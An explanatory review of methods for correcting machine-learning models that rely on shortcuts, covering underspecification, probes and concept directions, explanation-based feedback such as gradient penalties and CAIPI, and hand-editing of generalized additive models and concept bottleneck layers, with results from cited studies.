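# Correcting a trained model by editing or constraining the features people can read in it

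## A model that is right for the wrong reasons

Machine-learning researchers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the answers, or labels, in a set of examples. They then judge the model by how often it answers correctly on similar examples held back from training. Neither step examines how the model arrives at an answer, so a model can be right for the wrong reasons. For example, it may correctly label a photograph "waterbird" because of the lake behind the bird. One family of methods tries to correct this directly by having a person inspect the features a trained model uses and remove, reweight or constrain those the person judges unacceptable. Only testing can show whether such a correction holds on new cases and what else it changes in the model.

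A feature is something a model has learned to represent and can use in a decision, such as "water in the background". A concept is a feature that a person can name and recognise. Some features are not concepts, because image models also pick up fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples. Some image models recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach, and one pneumonia detector worked largely by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the chest X-ray.

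### Why training does not choose between reasons

An invented example shows how a shortcut stays hidden. A dataset has 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. In 950 of them, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. The other 50 photographs, 25 of each kind of bird, have the backgrounds swapped. A classifier that uses only the background gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. Another classifier uses only the bird and misclassifies one in twenty, whatever the background, so its accuracy is also 95%.

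The two differ on a balanced test, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. They differ more in worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever combination of true class and shortcut the model handles worst. The photographs here fall into four such groups: waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water and landbird on land.

| Invented classifier | The 1,000 photographs | Balanced test | Worst group |
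|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Reads only the bird, errs once in twenty | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Now suppose that all 1,000 photographs show the usual background. The shortcut and the intended feature then always agree, which is called perfect confounding, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them. Let *b* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let *g* be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the model answer "waterbird" whenever the score *s* = *u·b* + *v·g* is positive. In the training data *b* always equals *g*, so *s* = (*u* + *v*)·*b*, and the error depends only on *u* + *v*. Weights (*u*, *v*) of (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore fit equally well, however many photographs of the same kind are added. But on a waterbird over land the score is *u* − *v*, which gives the right answer for the first pair and the wrong answer for the second.

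The same holds for large networks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the error signal pushes a network's internal representation only in directions that reduce the error, so training doesn't distinguish between two features that reduce it equally well.

One might hope that a few counterexamples, like the 50 odd photographs above, would be enough to break the tie. Often they are not. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. On the training photographs it was at least 99.9% accurate in every group. On new ones it averaged 94.8%, but only 41.1% in the worst group. The network had fitted the rare faces without learning much that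 carried over to others like them. (On Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures built much like the invented example, the corresponding figures were 97.3% and 60.0%.)

The features a model ends up using often depend on something nobody chose for that purpose. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with similarly low error on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of one image network that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of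 2.4 points.

The language experiments by D'Amour and colleagues give more direct evidence about the reasons behind a model's answers. They built 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. All 100 matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). For many professions, the researchers then measured whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. So versions with similar scores on the ordinary test relied on gender to different degrees, depending on their seeds.

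A network's design can also affect which feature it learns to use. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network on pictures in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes, and the network learned to use location. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it applies the same detectors at every position.

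Underspecification differs from a problem that D'Amour and colleagues call structural, in which the shortcut predicts better than the intended feature. For example, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions that they suspected of being cancerous, and a classifier trained on those photographs came to rely on the ink. The ink may have recorded a judgement based on facts that are not in the picture, in which case the most accurate model for that data has to use it. When training is merely underspecified, an equally accurate model that is right for acceptable reasons exists, and the task is to find it. In the structural case, a person who forbids the shortcut should expect a lower score on familiar data and has to be willing to accept it.

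### Present in the model, or used by it

Whether a correction can work also depends on whether the model has learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with pictures in two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn. The bottom half showed the intended feature, which was harder to learn, such as a coat or a dress. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers then fitted a small classifier to the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer), using pictures in which the halves varied independently. This classifier could identify the garment with high accuracy, which showed that the network had represented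 the garment but had not used it.

The exception was when the bottom half of the images showed cars and trucks and the two halves agreed perfectly in training. In that case, the researchers recovered the intended feature much less well. Still, the general finding is encouraging for model editing, because it implies that a repair often only needs to shift weight from one existing feature to another. On Waterbirds, a network with 38.4% worst-group accuracy reached 94% once the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

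A small classifier of this kind, called a probe, tests whether a concept can be read from a model's activations. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's answers depend on it, because the probe and the model learn separately. He reviews an experiment in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the model's task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. A probe can also learn a shortcut of its own. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), the accuracy of one probe for harmful requests fell from 99.6% on familiar data to 29.5% on an unseen collection.

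Many methods need a concept direction, the direction in the model's activations along which a concept varies. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to find one from examples. A person collects pictures that show the concept, say a few dozen pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the concept direction is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. The model's sensitivity to the concept is how fast its score for "zebra" rises after a small step along that vector. This equals ∇*h* · **v**, where *h* is the score as a function of the activations and **v** is the concept direction. Even a random set of pictures would yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures,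 and discard concepts whose results are not consistent.

A simpler method than training a probe is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. The two methods can give different directions. Fel and colleagues point out that a probe is trained to find the direction that detects the concept most accurately, which may not be the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. Someone who wants to change a model, rather than just monitor it, usually needs the second direction.

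Fel and colleagues also distinguish reliance, the degree to which an output would change if the concept changed, from expression, the degree to which the concept appears in a model's outputs or activations. A person might object to either. A model that screens résumés may well represent an applicant's gender, but the objection is to a score that depends on it. With harmful content, the objection is mainly to expression in the outputs, since a model has to recognise a harmful request, and rely on that recognition, in order to refuse it.

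### The correction loop

These methods follow a common loop. A person inspects the features behind the model's answers, judges which are acceptable, edits or constrains the others, retrains the model if the edit requires it, and tests the result, repeating the process if the test reveals something new. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, trace the idea to a program that sorted email and displayed the words behind each decision. Relabeling a colleague's message about baseball as personal corrects one answer but doesn't let the user choose which words the program will use next time. By marking a word as irrelevant, the user can correct the reason behind the answer.

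So the person adds a norm about which reasons are allowed, which the labels do not contain. In the perfectly confounded bird photographs, every label is correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Fel and colleagues state the norm as a constraint. Ordinary training minimises an error *R*(*θ*) over the model's weights *θ*. Corrected training minimises the same error subject to *ω*(*θ*) ≤ *ε*, where *ω* measures how far the model violates the norm and *ε* is the violation a person will tolerate. When several models have the same error, the constraint excludes those that violate the norm by more than *ε*.

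The norm may not be a good one. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medicine people may want a model to improve on human judgement. A doctor who removes an unfamiliar but genuine sign of disease makes the model worse. The loop also assumes that the display is accurate. The principles that Teso and colleagues list include explanations faithful to the model's actual reasoning, changes that a user can easily reverse, and clear notice of what each change did. They found no general method that met all their principles.

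Some models have the first step of the loop built into their design. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies one such design, in which the model first predicts named concepts from the input, such as a bird's wing colour or bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A person can replace a predicted value, which is called an intervention, and the model then recomputes its answer.

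### Four tests of a correction

A correction should at least hold on new cases of the same kind. If a person has marked the water as irrelevant in twenty photographs, testing the model on new photographs from the same source will show whether the change reaches beyond those twenty. This test is necessary but weak, because the background-only classifier scores 95% on such photographs without any correction.

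A harder test is whether the correction holds on inputs where the shortcut and the intended feature disagree. Worst-group accuracy measures this, but only if somebody has identified the shortcut and labelled the test pictures for it. D'Amour and colleagues describe two other checks. One is to run the whole test under changed conditions, such as a new camera or a new hospital. The other is to alter a single thing in an input, such as the background, and see whether the answer changes. These checks do not always agree with worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by retraining only a network's final layer on a small set of balanced examples. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the same procedure, including on medical data, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve worst-group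 accuracy and still leave the model susceptible to the shortcut.

The correction should also leave acceptable behaviour alone, and any change to it is a side effect. On the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to minimise its error on the worst group, with a strong penalty against memorising examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%, which most people would accept. But averages can hide many changes in individual answers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 near-identical image networks, and pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16% of the standard test pictures. So anyone who retrains a model from scratch to remove a shortcut has to compare the answers that changed with those that retraining alone would have changed.

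The last test is whether the correction extends to other tasks and survives further training. Developers constantly reuse and retrain models, and a network that has stopped relying on the background to classify birds may do so again when someone adapts it to classify boats. Further training can undo a correction even while the correction is still being applied. While Fel and colleagues were penalising the direction that carried background information, the network moved that information to a new direction. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes overlapping criteria for research that explains models, including that results generalise across settings and random seeds and that an intervention hits its target without degrading other capabilities. Another criterion is that the method do better than simpler alternatives such as fine-tuning or a reworded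 prompt. In May 2026, the paper described targeted repairs of this kind as "not yet fully practical".

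## Telling a model which parts of its explanation are wrong

In the most direct form of the correction loop, the program shows an answer and the parts of the input that led to it, a person marks the parts that should not have counted, and the next round of training uses the marks. Teso and Kersting (2019) named this explanatory interactive learning in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. When an answer is wrong, their method asks only for the correct label, as ordinary labelling does. The method also handles a new case, in which the answer is right but the explanation is wrong. A label adds nothing there, so the person marks the parts that the model wrongly treats as relevant.

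Such an explanation is usually a set of highlighted words or a heat map laid over a picture. It is built from attribution scores, which measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One common score is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a single pixel changes slightly. Another method, LIME, hides or alters chunks of the input many times, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs and reports the chunks with the largest weights. Grad-CAM draws a coarser heat map from the last convolutional layer of an image network. These methods can give different results for the same model.

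### Penalising the marked parts, or altering them

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested their method on handwritten digits with a decoy. Each 28 × 28 pixel picture has a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training pictures, the square's brightness is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 7 has a square of brightness 80. In the test pictures, the brightness is random. A small network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits.

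Suppose that a person looks at one training picture of a 7, finds the square highlighted in the explanation and marks its 16 pixels. Ross and colleagues turn these marks into an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For this one picture the loss is

*L* = −Σₖ *y*ₖ log *ŷ*ₖ + *λ*₁ Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₖ)² + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Here *ŷ*ₖ is the probability that the network gives to digit *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the true digit and 0 for the others, so the term is small when the network gives "7" a high probability. The second term, which is new, penalizes the input gradient at the marked pixels. The mask *a*ⱼ is 1 for the 16 marked pixels and 0 for the other 768, and the derivative is the input gradient, which measures how fast the sum of the ten digits' log-probabilities changes as pixel *j* gets brighter. Squaring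 it makes increases and decreases count equally. The third term is standard and keeps the network's weights *θ* small. For a whole dataset, the first two terms are sums over all the pictures.

Ross and colleagues set *λ*₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments. If the gradient at each of the 16 marked pixels is 0.01, the second term is 1,000 × 16 × 0.0001 = 1.6, which is about the size of the first term when the model gives the right digit a probability of only 20%. Training can lower the second term by making the output less sensitive to the square, and the term doesn't penalize sensitivity to the pixels that form the 7.

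CAIPI, the method of Teso and Kersting, changes the data and leaves the loss alone. It runs in rounds:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, typically one about which the model is unsure.
2. It shows the person the model's answer and a LIME explanation.
3. The person gives the label and, if the answer is right for the wrong reasons, marks the irrelevant parts.
4. The program makes a few copies of the example, alters the marked parts and keeps the label.
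5. It adds the example and its copies to the training set and retrains the model.

For the marked 7, the copies might have squares of brightness 30, 130 and 230, all with the label "7". A network that uses only the square would classify them as 9, 5 and 1, so the shortcut now produces errors in training. CAIPI works with any model that can be retrained, whereas the penalty needs a model whose gradients the program can compute. But someone has to decide how to alter the marked part, which is easy for a grey square and harder for a patient's age in a medical record.

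The bird classifier from the opening section, with score *s* = *u·b* + *v·g* for bird and background, shows how the two methods differ. The gradient of the score with respect to the background is *v*, so penalising its square favours weights of (1, 0) over (0, 1), although both fit the labels equally well. Training on copies with the background swapped also rules out (0, 1), which misclassifies every copy. But weights of (1, 0.5) still classify all the copies correctly, so the model can still rely partly on the background. Teso and Kersting show that for one family of linear classifiers the copies push a weight like *v* towards zero, but only approximately.

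On the decoy digits, Ross and colleagues' penalty brought test accuracy back to its level on ordinary digits. They also tested perfect confounding in a smaller experiment, using tiny coloured pictures in which two rules always agreed, so the labels fit both. In each picture, either the four corners had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours, or neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time, but switched to the other rule when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. The switch required marks on about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the set, or on only 50 when every training batch included marked pictures.

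Setting *λ*₁ is difficult because developers normally tune such values on held-out data, and here the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms are of similar size. In their test, a value wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but one that was far too high reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

They also offer a procedure for when nobody knows which reason is wrong. The program trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains a second model that has to avoid them, and repeats the process. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the decoy digits, the second model matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, though some later models relied on the square again.

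Teso and Kersting put similar squares on 70,000 pictures of clothing and simulated a user who marked every training picture perfectly. Test accuracy was 48.2% without correction. It rose to 82.1% with one altered copy per picture and 85.8% with five, compared with 85.3% with the gradient penalty. They also found that the model must be able to follow the correction. On the coloured pictures, the copies hardly changed a linear classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but clearly changed one that favours a few.

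### Saying what should count

Both methods only let a user tell the model to ignore something. A user may also want to say what a feature should mean, especially when the model's answer is wrong. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that labels a skier as a skateboarder because of the helmet. The user marks the skis as evidence against "skateboarding" rather than telling the classifier to ignore the helmet, which is a reasonable sign of skateboarding. The program finds the 50 unlabelled image patches most similar to the skis, adds the photographs that contain them to the training set as negative examples, and retrains. In general, the program gathers or generates examples that have the marked feature, labels them according to the advice, and can give more weight to those closest to the original case. The weighting keeps the advice local. For example,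 someone who wants more papers about "BERT" in language processing probably doesn't want papers about the BERT gene.

The benefit was largest when labels were scarce. Across 20 kinds of object, with two labelled examples each, LIMEADE raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while the comparison method raised it by 8.2. With ten examples, Lee and colleagues found no significant gain. They then built the method into a public website that recommends research papers, and 21 people tried it with and without the option to approve or reject topics. All 21 felt more in control with the option, and 17 trusted the system more. But when they rated recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, their ratings did not differ significantly. An analysis of 30 other users' logs did find a small overall improvement, which shrank as users rated more papers.

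On the website, explaining recommendations also conflicted with collecting feedback. When a user approved "fairness", papers about fairness rose to the top and the same word appeared throughout their explanations, leaving few new topics to judge. Lee and colleagues therefore showed more varied terms, including some that had contributed less to the recommendation. This gave users more terms to respond to but made the explanations slightly less accurate.

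For pictures, the usual positive instruction is "look at this". *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared it with "ignore this" on clothing pictures that contained decoys. The heat map's overlap with the garment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without feedback, 0.44 when the feedback marked the garment and 0.65 when it marked the decoy. Accuracy was nearly the same with the two kinds of feedback (85.2% and 85.5%), and both were below the 87.7% the network reached without feedback.

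That last figure suggests that there was little shortcut to remove. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran a harder version, in which decoys cut a network's accuracy on clothing from 89.1% to 58.3%. Rewarding the network for attending to the garment left accuracy at 58.2%. Such a reward doesn't stop a network from using the decoy as well. Penalising gradients on the decoy restored accuracy to 89.4%, and training on altered copies raised it to 87.7%. Friedrich and colleagues add that people usually find it easier to point out a wrong reason than to specify the right one, since most of a picture is irrelevant.

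### From places to properties

A user can mark a region of a picture as irrelevant, but can't use the mark to rule out only the colour in that region. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, and a network that scored 100% on the training pictures scored only 23% when the colours changed. When the network mistook a 0 for a 9 because of its colour, the heat map highlighted the digit, as it should. A user had no region to mark as irrelevant, because the digit and its colour occupied the same pixels.

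The remedy is to explain the answer in named concepts. Stammer and colleagues built a two-stage model. The first stage turns a picture of simple objects into a table listing each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second computes the answer from the table. This resembles a concept bottleneck model, except that the concepts belong to separate objects. Attribution then scores each entry in the table, so a person can mark "grey" as irrelevant without also marking the grey cube as irrelevant. The same kind of penalty can act on a concept direction inside a network that has no such table, as a later section describes.

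The test set has three classes of scene. The first contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is grey in every training picture but can be any colour in the test pictures. In the second class, the material of a sphere is a similar shortcut. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on held-out pictures with the shortcuts and 70.3% on pictures without them. Marking the relevant objects made its heat maps visibly better, but accuracy without the shortcuts only rose to 70.8%. On the same pictures, feedback on the two-stage model's concepts raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 91.3%.

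That gain should be discounted somewhat, because the simulated user supplied the complete rule for each class, which is close to telling the model the answer, and because the researchers had already trained the first stage on labelled objects. A more realistic test used a single instruction for all pictures, never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, well within the variation between runs. Marks on regions can also help, and raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3% on a seven-class version of the task.

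### Better heat maps without better answers

So a better explanation may or may not come with better accuracy on data where the shortcut fails. The two are harder to compare outside artificial datasets. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the loop to plant images. The dataset, as Stammer and colleagues describe it, has about 2,400 images in two classes, and each image has 64 channels, compared with three in a colour photograph. The shortcut lies in a different part of the image from the relevant features, so a user can target it by marking regions. According to Lee and colleagues, Schramowski's group tested altered copies only on decoy digits and used a version of the gradient penalty in its other experiments. The plant results are therefore evidence about the penalty rather than about CAIPI.

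*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, February 2026) gives more detail on photographs with natural shortcuts. The researchers collected 1,830 photographs of one person each, half labelled male and half female, and trained a network to classify them as male or female. They used existing outlines of each person to simulate a user who marks the whole background as irrelevant. They compared CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a hybrid that applies the penalty while training on altered copies, in 22 combinations of settings.

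| Training | Overlap of explanation with the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.316 | 74.6% |
| CAIPI, setting with the best overlap | 0.502 | 66.1% |
| CAIPI, setting with the best accuracy | 0.343 | 75.4% |
| Gradient penalty, best setting on both measures | 0.356 | 72.4% |
| Hybrid, setting with the best accuracy | 0.463 | 74.9% |

The best overlap came with a loss of more than eight points of accuracy. Only two of the 22 combinations were more accurate than the original network, by about two of the 257 test pictures at most. Overlap also depended heavily on the choice of examples. CAIPI reached its best overlap with five copies each of pictures that the network had classified correctly and confidently. With five copies each of pictures the network was unsure about, overlap fell to 0.229, worse than with no feedback.

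The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so a background that predicted gender in one set probably predicted it in the other. A network that stops using the background ought to lose some accuracy on the test pictures, so the lower accuracy does not mean the feedback failed. Showing that it worked would take a test on photographs with the usual backgrounds swapped, because the better overlap is not enough evidence. The outlines also include people's clothes, so the feedback does not correct a network that predicts gender from clothing, which is again a fault of "what" rather than "where".

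### When a clean explanation hides the shortcut

The main objection to this approach is that training might correct the explanation and leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues argue only that constraining an explanation should change the model's behaviour if the explanation describes that behaviour faithfully. An input gradient is accurate only for very small changes to the input. A network might respond to the grey square in steps, giving the same output for any brightness between 70 and 90 and a different one above 100. In the training picture of a 7, the square's brightness is 80, so the gradient there is zero. The penalty is therefore also zero and the heat map doesn't highlight the square, even though the network still uses it.

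Friedrich and colleagues provide the best test of whether this happens. They trained networks with six methods of feedback and scored how strongly three kinds of explanation highlighted the shortcut, including kinds that the training had not used. These are some of their results on decoy digits, where a lower score means that the explanation highlights the square less:

| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
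|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4% |
| Altered copies | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 98.9% |
| Reward for attending to the digit | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 96.6% |

Each penalty worked best on the score it was designed to lower. Someone who checked the first penalty with input gradients alone would conclude that the network had stopped using the square, but LIME still gave the square about half its original score. The objection therefore holds for the explanations, but it is weaker for behaviour, because test accuracy was the same as for a network that had never seen a decoy (98.8%). If LIME was detecting real reliance on the square, that reliance seldom changed an answer. The reward made the Grad-CAM maps worse while accuracy rose by nearly 18 points, so explanations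 and accuracy don't always improve together.

The objection is harder to answer on the photographs of skin lesions that Friedrich and colleagues also used. No method raised accuracy above the uncorrected network's 88.4%. One penalty, based on a fourth kind of attribution, gave 87.9% accuracy and cut the Grad-CAM score for the shortcut from 35.2 to 5.4, but the input-gradient score fell only from 33.2 to 25.5, and the LIME score rose from 63.6 to 67.4. Whether a developer would report a large improvement, a smaller one or none therefore depends on which score they checked.

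Misleading explanations matter because people believe them. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated classifier in training. Without explanations, 35% thought it had learned the correct rule. That share rose to 65% when the same answers came with explanations that settled on the right pixels, and fell to 12% when the explanations did not settle there. If a penalty makes the heat map look right without improving the model, people will still trust the model more.

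Some good replies weaken the objection, but none removes it. One is to check the result with a kind of explanation that wasn't used in training. A stronger check uses no explanations and alters the shortcut itself, as in the single-change test from the opening section. Here, giving the 7 a new square would expose the step-like network at once, and the decoy test sets in effect do this. CAIPI builds the same check into training. It uses explanations to find the fault, but then trains the model on answers to altered pictures, so training doesn't optimise an explanation score. CAIPI can still fail if the alterations are poorly chosen, since a network can learn to ignore inverted or recoloured backgrounds and still use real ones.

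All of these replies require someone to know what the shortcut is and be able to change it. When the shortcut is a grey square, changing it takes one line of code. Lee and colleagues complain that too much of the evidence comes from such cases, where a single piece of feedback fixes the whole problem. The marks in most of these experiments were also simulated and had no errors. Real users will miss some shortcuts and mark some genuine evidence as irrelevant, and their judgements may depend on the order in which they see the examples.

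## Changing readable weights by hand

Some models compute their score by adding terms that each depend on one readable feature. A person can delete a term and change the score by a known amount, without any training. Marking part of an explanation is less direct, because the person has to wait for retraining to see how much the mark changed the model.

The standard example is the generalized additive model, or GAM. For a yes-or-no outcome it computes

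log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

where *p* is the predicted probability, *β*₀ is a constant and each function *f*ⱼ turns the value of one feature into a number of points. The function for age can have any shape, and a person can inspect it as a curve on a chart.

Suppose a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia has a constant of −2.0. For one patient, it adds 0.4 for age and 0.3 for blood pressure, and subtracts 0.5 for asthma. The patient's score is −1.8, a risk of 14%. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the score to −1.3 and the risk to 21%. The same edit adds 0.5 to the score of every patient with asthma and leaves all other scores unchanged. Its effect on the risk depends on the other terms, so an asthma patient whose score was −4.0 goes from 1.8% to only 2.9%.

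### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues reported the real case behind this example in 2015, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) returned to it. A GAM trained on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive care, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might then deny them that care. Testing on held-out records could not reveal the problem, because those records contain the same pattern.

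Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program that shows each curve and lets people reshape it without writing code. A user selects a stretch of the curve and can drag it up or down, level it with its neighbour, replace it with a straight line or delete its effect. Another tool makes the stretch only rise or only fall, changing it as little as possible. The team deleted the effect of asthma. Because the program centres each feature's scores so that zero is the average contribution, the edited model treats asthma as neither raising nor lowering the risk from its average. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

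The same model predicted that patients over 100 had about the same risk as patients 30 years younger. With a physician, the team levelled the curve so that these patients got the same score as slightly younger ones. GAM Changer recalculates accuracy after every edit, for everyone and for chosen groups, so users can see some side effects before deciding whether to keep the edit. Overall accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points, and among the 28 patients the edit affected, the model wrongly classified two more survivors as deaths. The program also showed that women made up a disproportionate share of the 28.

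Editing another model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, required finer judgements. Its risk curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip. For fast breathing, the physician made the curve rise steadily but avoided a straight line, which would have erased a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom have sepsis. For very low blood pressure, the physician raised the predicted risk even though many of those readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. A doctor screening for prostate cancer might reasonably prefer to risk the missed case.

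Wang and colleagues evaluated the program with seven data scientists, recruited through the message board of a GAM software library, who had all built GAMs at work. Each spent about an hour with a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan, then rated the program on seven-point scales. The average ratings were 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. The study did not measure whether the edited models made better decisions, and it had no comparison group. Wang and colleagues accept that an edited model needs testing in its intended use, and they planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital.

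The participants also disagreed about what to edit. The model's score for repayment rose as debt payments went from 0% to 3% of income. Five of the seven found this plausible, since people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five flattened the rise anyway. One did not want to punish people for having no debt, and the other expected that features such as the number of open accounts would still reflect inexperience. A third participant left the rise in place, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

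### Readable terms on top of a trained network

A GAM needs features that are readable to begin with, and pixels are not. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore add readable terms to an image network that someone has already trained:

1. They find a concept direction for each of a list of named concepts, usually from 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. Alternatively, they get the direction from the concept's name with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space.
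2. They score each picture on each concept by measuring how far its activations extend along that direction.
3. They replace the network's final layer with a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, and train it to compute the answer from the concept scores.

A user can set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, so that the dog score no longer counts towards "table" in any picture. This edit differs from an intervention, which corrects a concept's value in a single case.

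The readable layer can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the original network classified 70.1% of pictures correctly, while the version with 170 concepts classified 52.0% correctly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised this to 68.0% by adding a second layer that takes the full activations as input. But people cannot read that layer, and the model can use a shortcut through it.

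The test covered ten tasks with a known shortcut. In one, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. Deleting the shortcut's weight and rescaling the others raised average accuracy on the affected class from 65.6% to 75.0% in the readable version, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% in the version with the second layer. Training further on pictures like the test pictures brought both versions to about 86%.

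The rescaling accounts for most of that gain. Deleting the weight without rescaling raised accuracy to only 68.6%, and accuracy fell in three of the ten tasks. Suppose the class "table" has weights of 2 for "dog", 1 for "legs" and 1 for "wood". Deleting "dog" cuts the total from 4 to 2, so the model tends to predict another class even when the picture shows a table. Doubling the two remaining weights restores the total.

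### Thirty people prune a model

A user may not know what the shortcut is, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models for nine tasks with five classes each. One class in each task had a shortcut, such as a cat in every training picture of a keyboard. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class and removed those they thought would stop the model from working on new pictures. They did not know the shortcut, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine tasks.

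The researchers compared the results with those from two other ways of removing the same number of concepts. One picked concepts at random from the ten. The other used labelled pictures from the test conditions to pick, one at a time, the concepts whose removal helped most. The table's figures for all five classes are averages of the results the researchers give for each task.

| Edit to the readable version | Class with the shortcut | All five classes |
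|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Random removal | 60.4% | 79.9% |
| Removal by volunteers | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Removal guided by test-condition data | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Further training on test-condition data | 82.4% | 79.9% |

Random removal slightly reduced accuracy, so the gain came from the volunteers' choices. They took an average of 34 seconds per task and got over 80% of the gain that was possible with data from the test conditions. All 30 improved the models on average, though only eight did so in every task. The other classes hardly suffered. The class with the shortcut supplied a fifth of the test pictures, so its gain of 9.9 points should raise overall accuracy by about 2.0 points if nothing else changed, and the actual rise was 1.9. Further training helped the affected class more but did so partly at the expense of the others. (In the version with the unreadable layer,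 further training gave the best result on both measures.)

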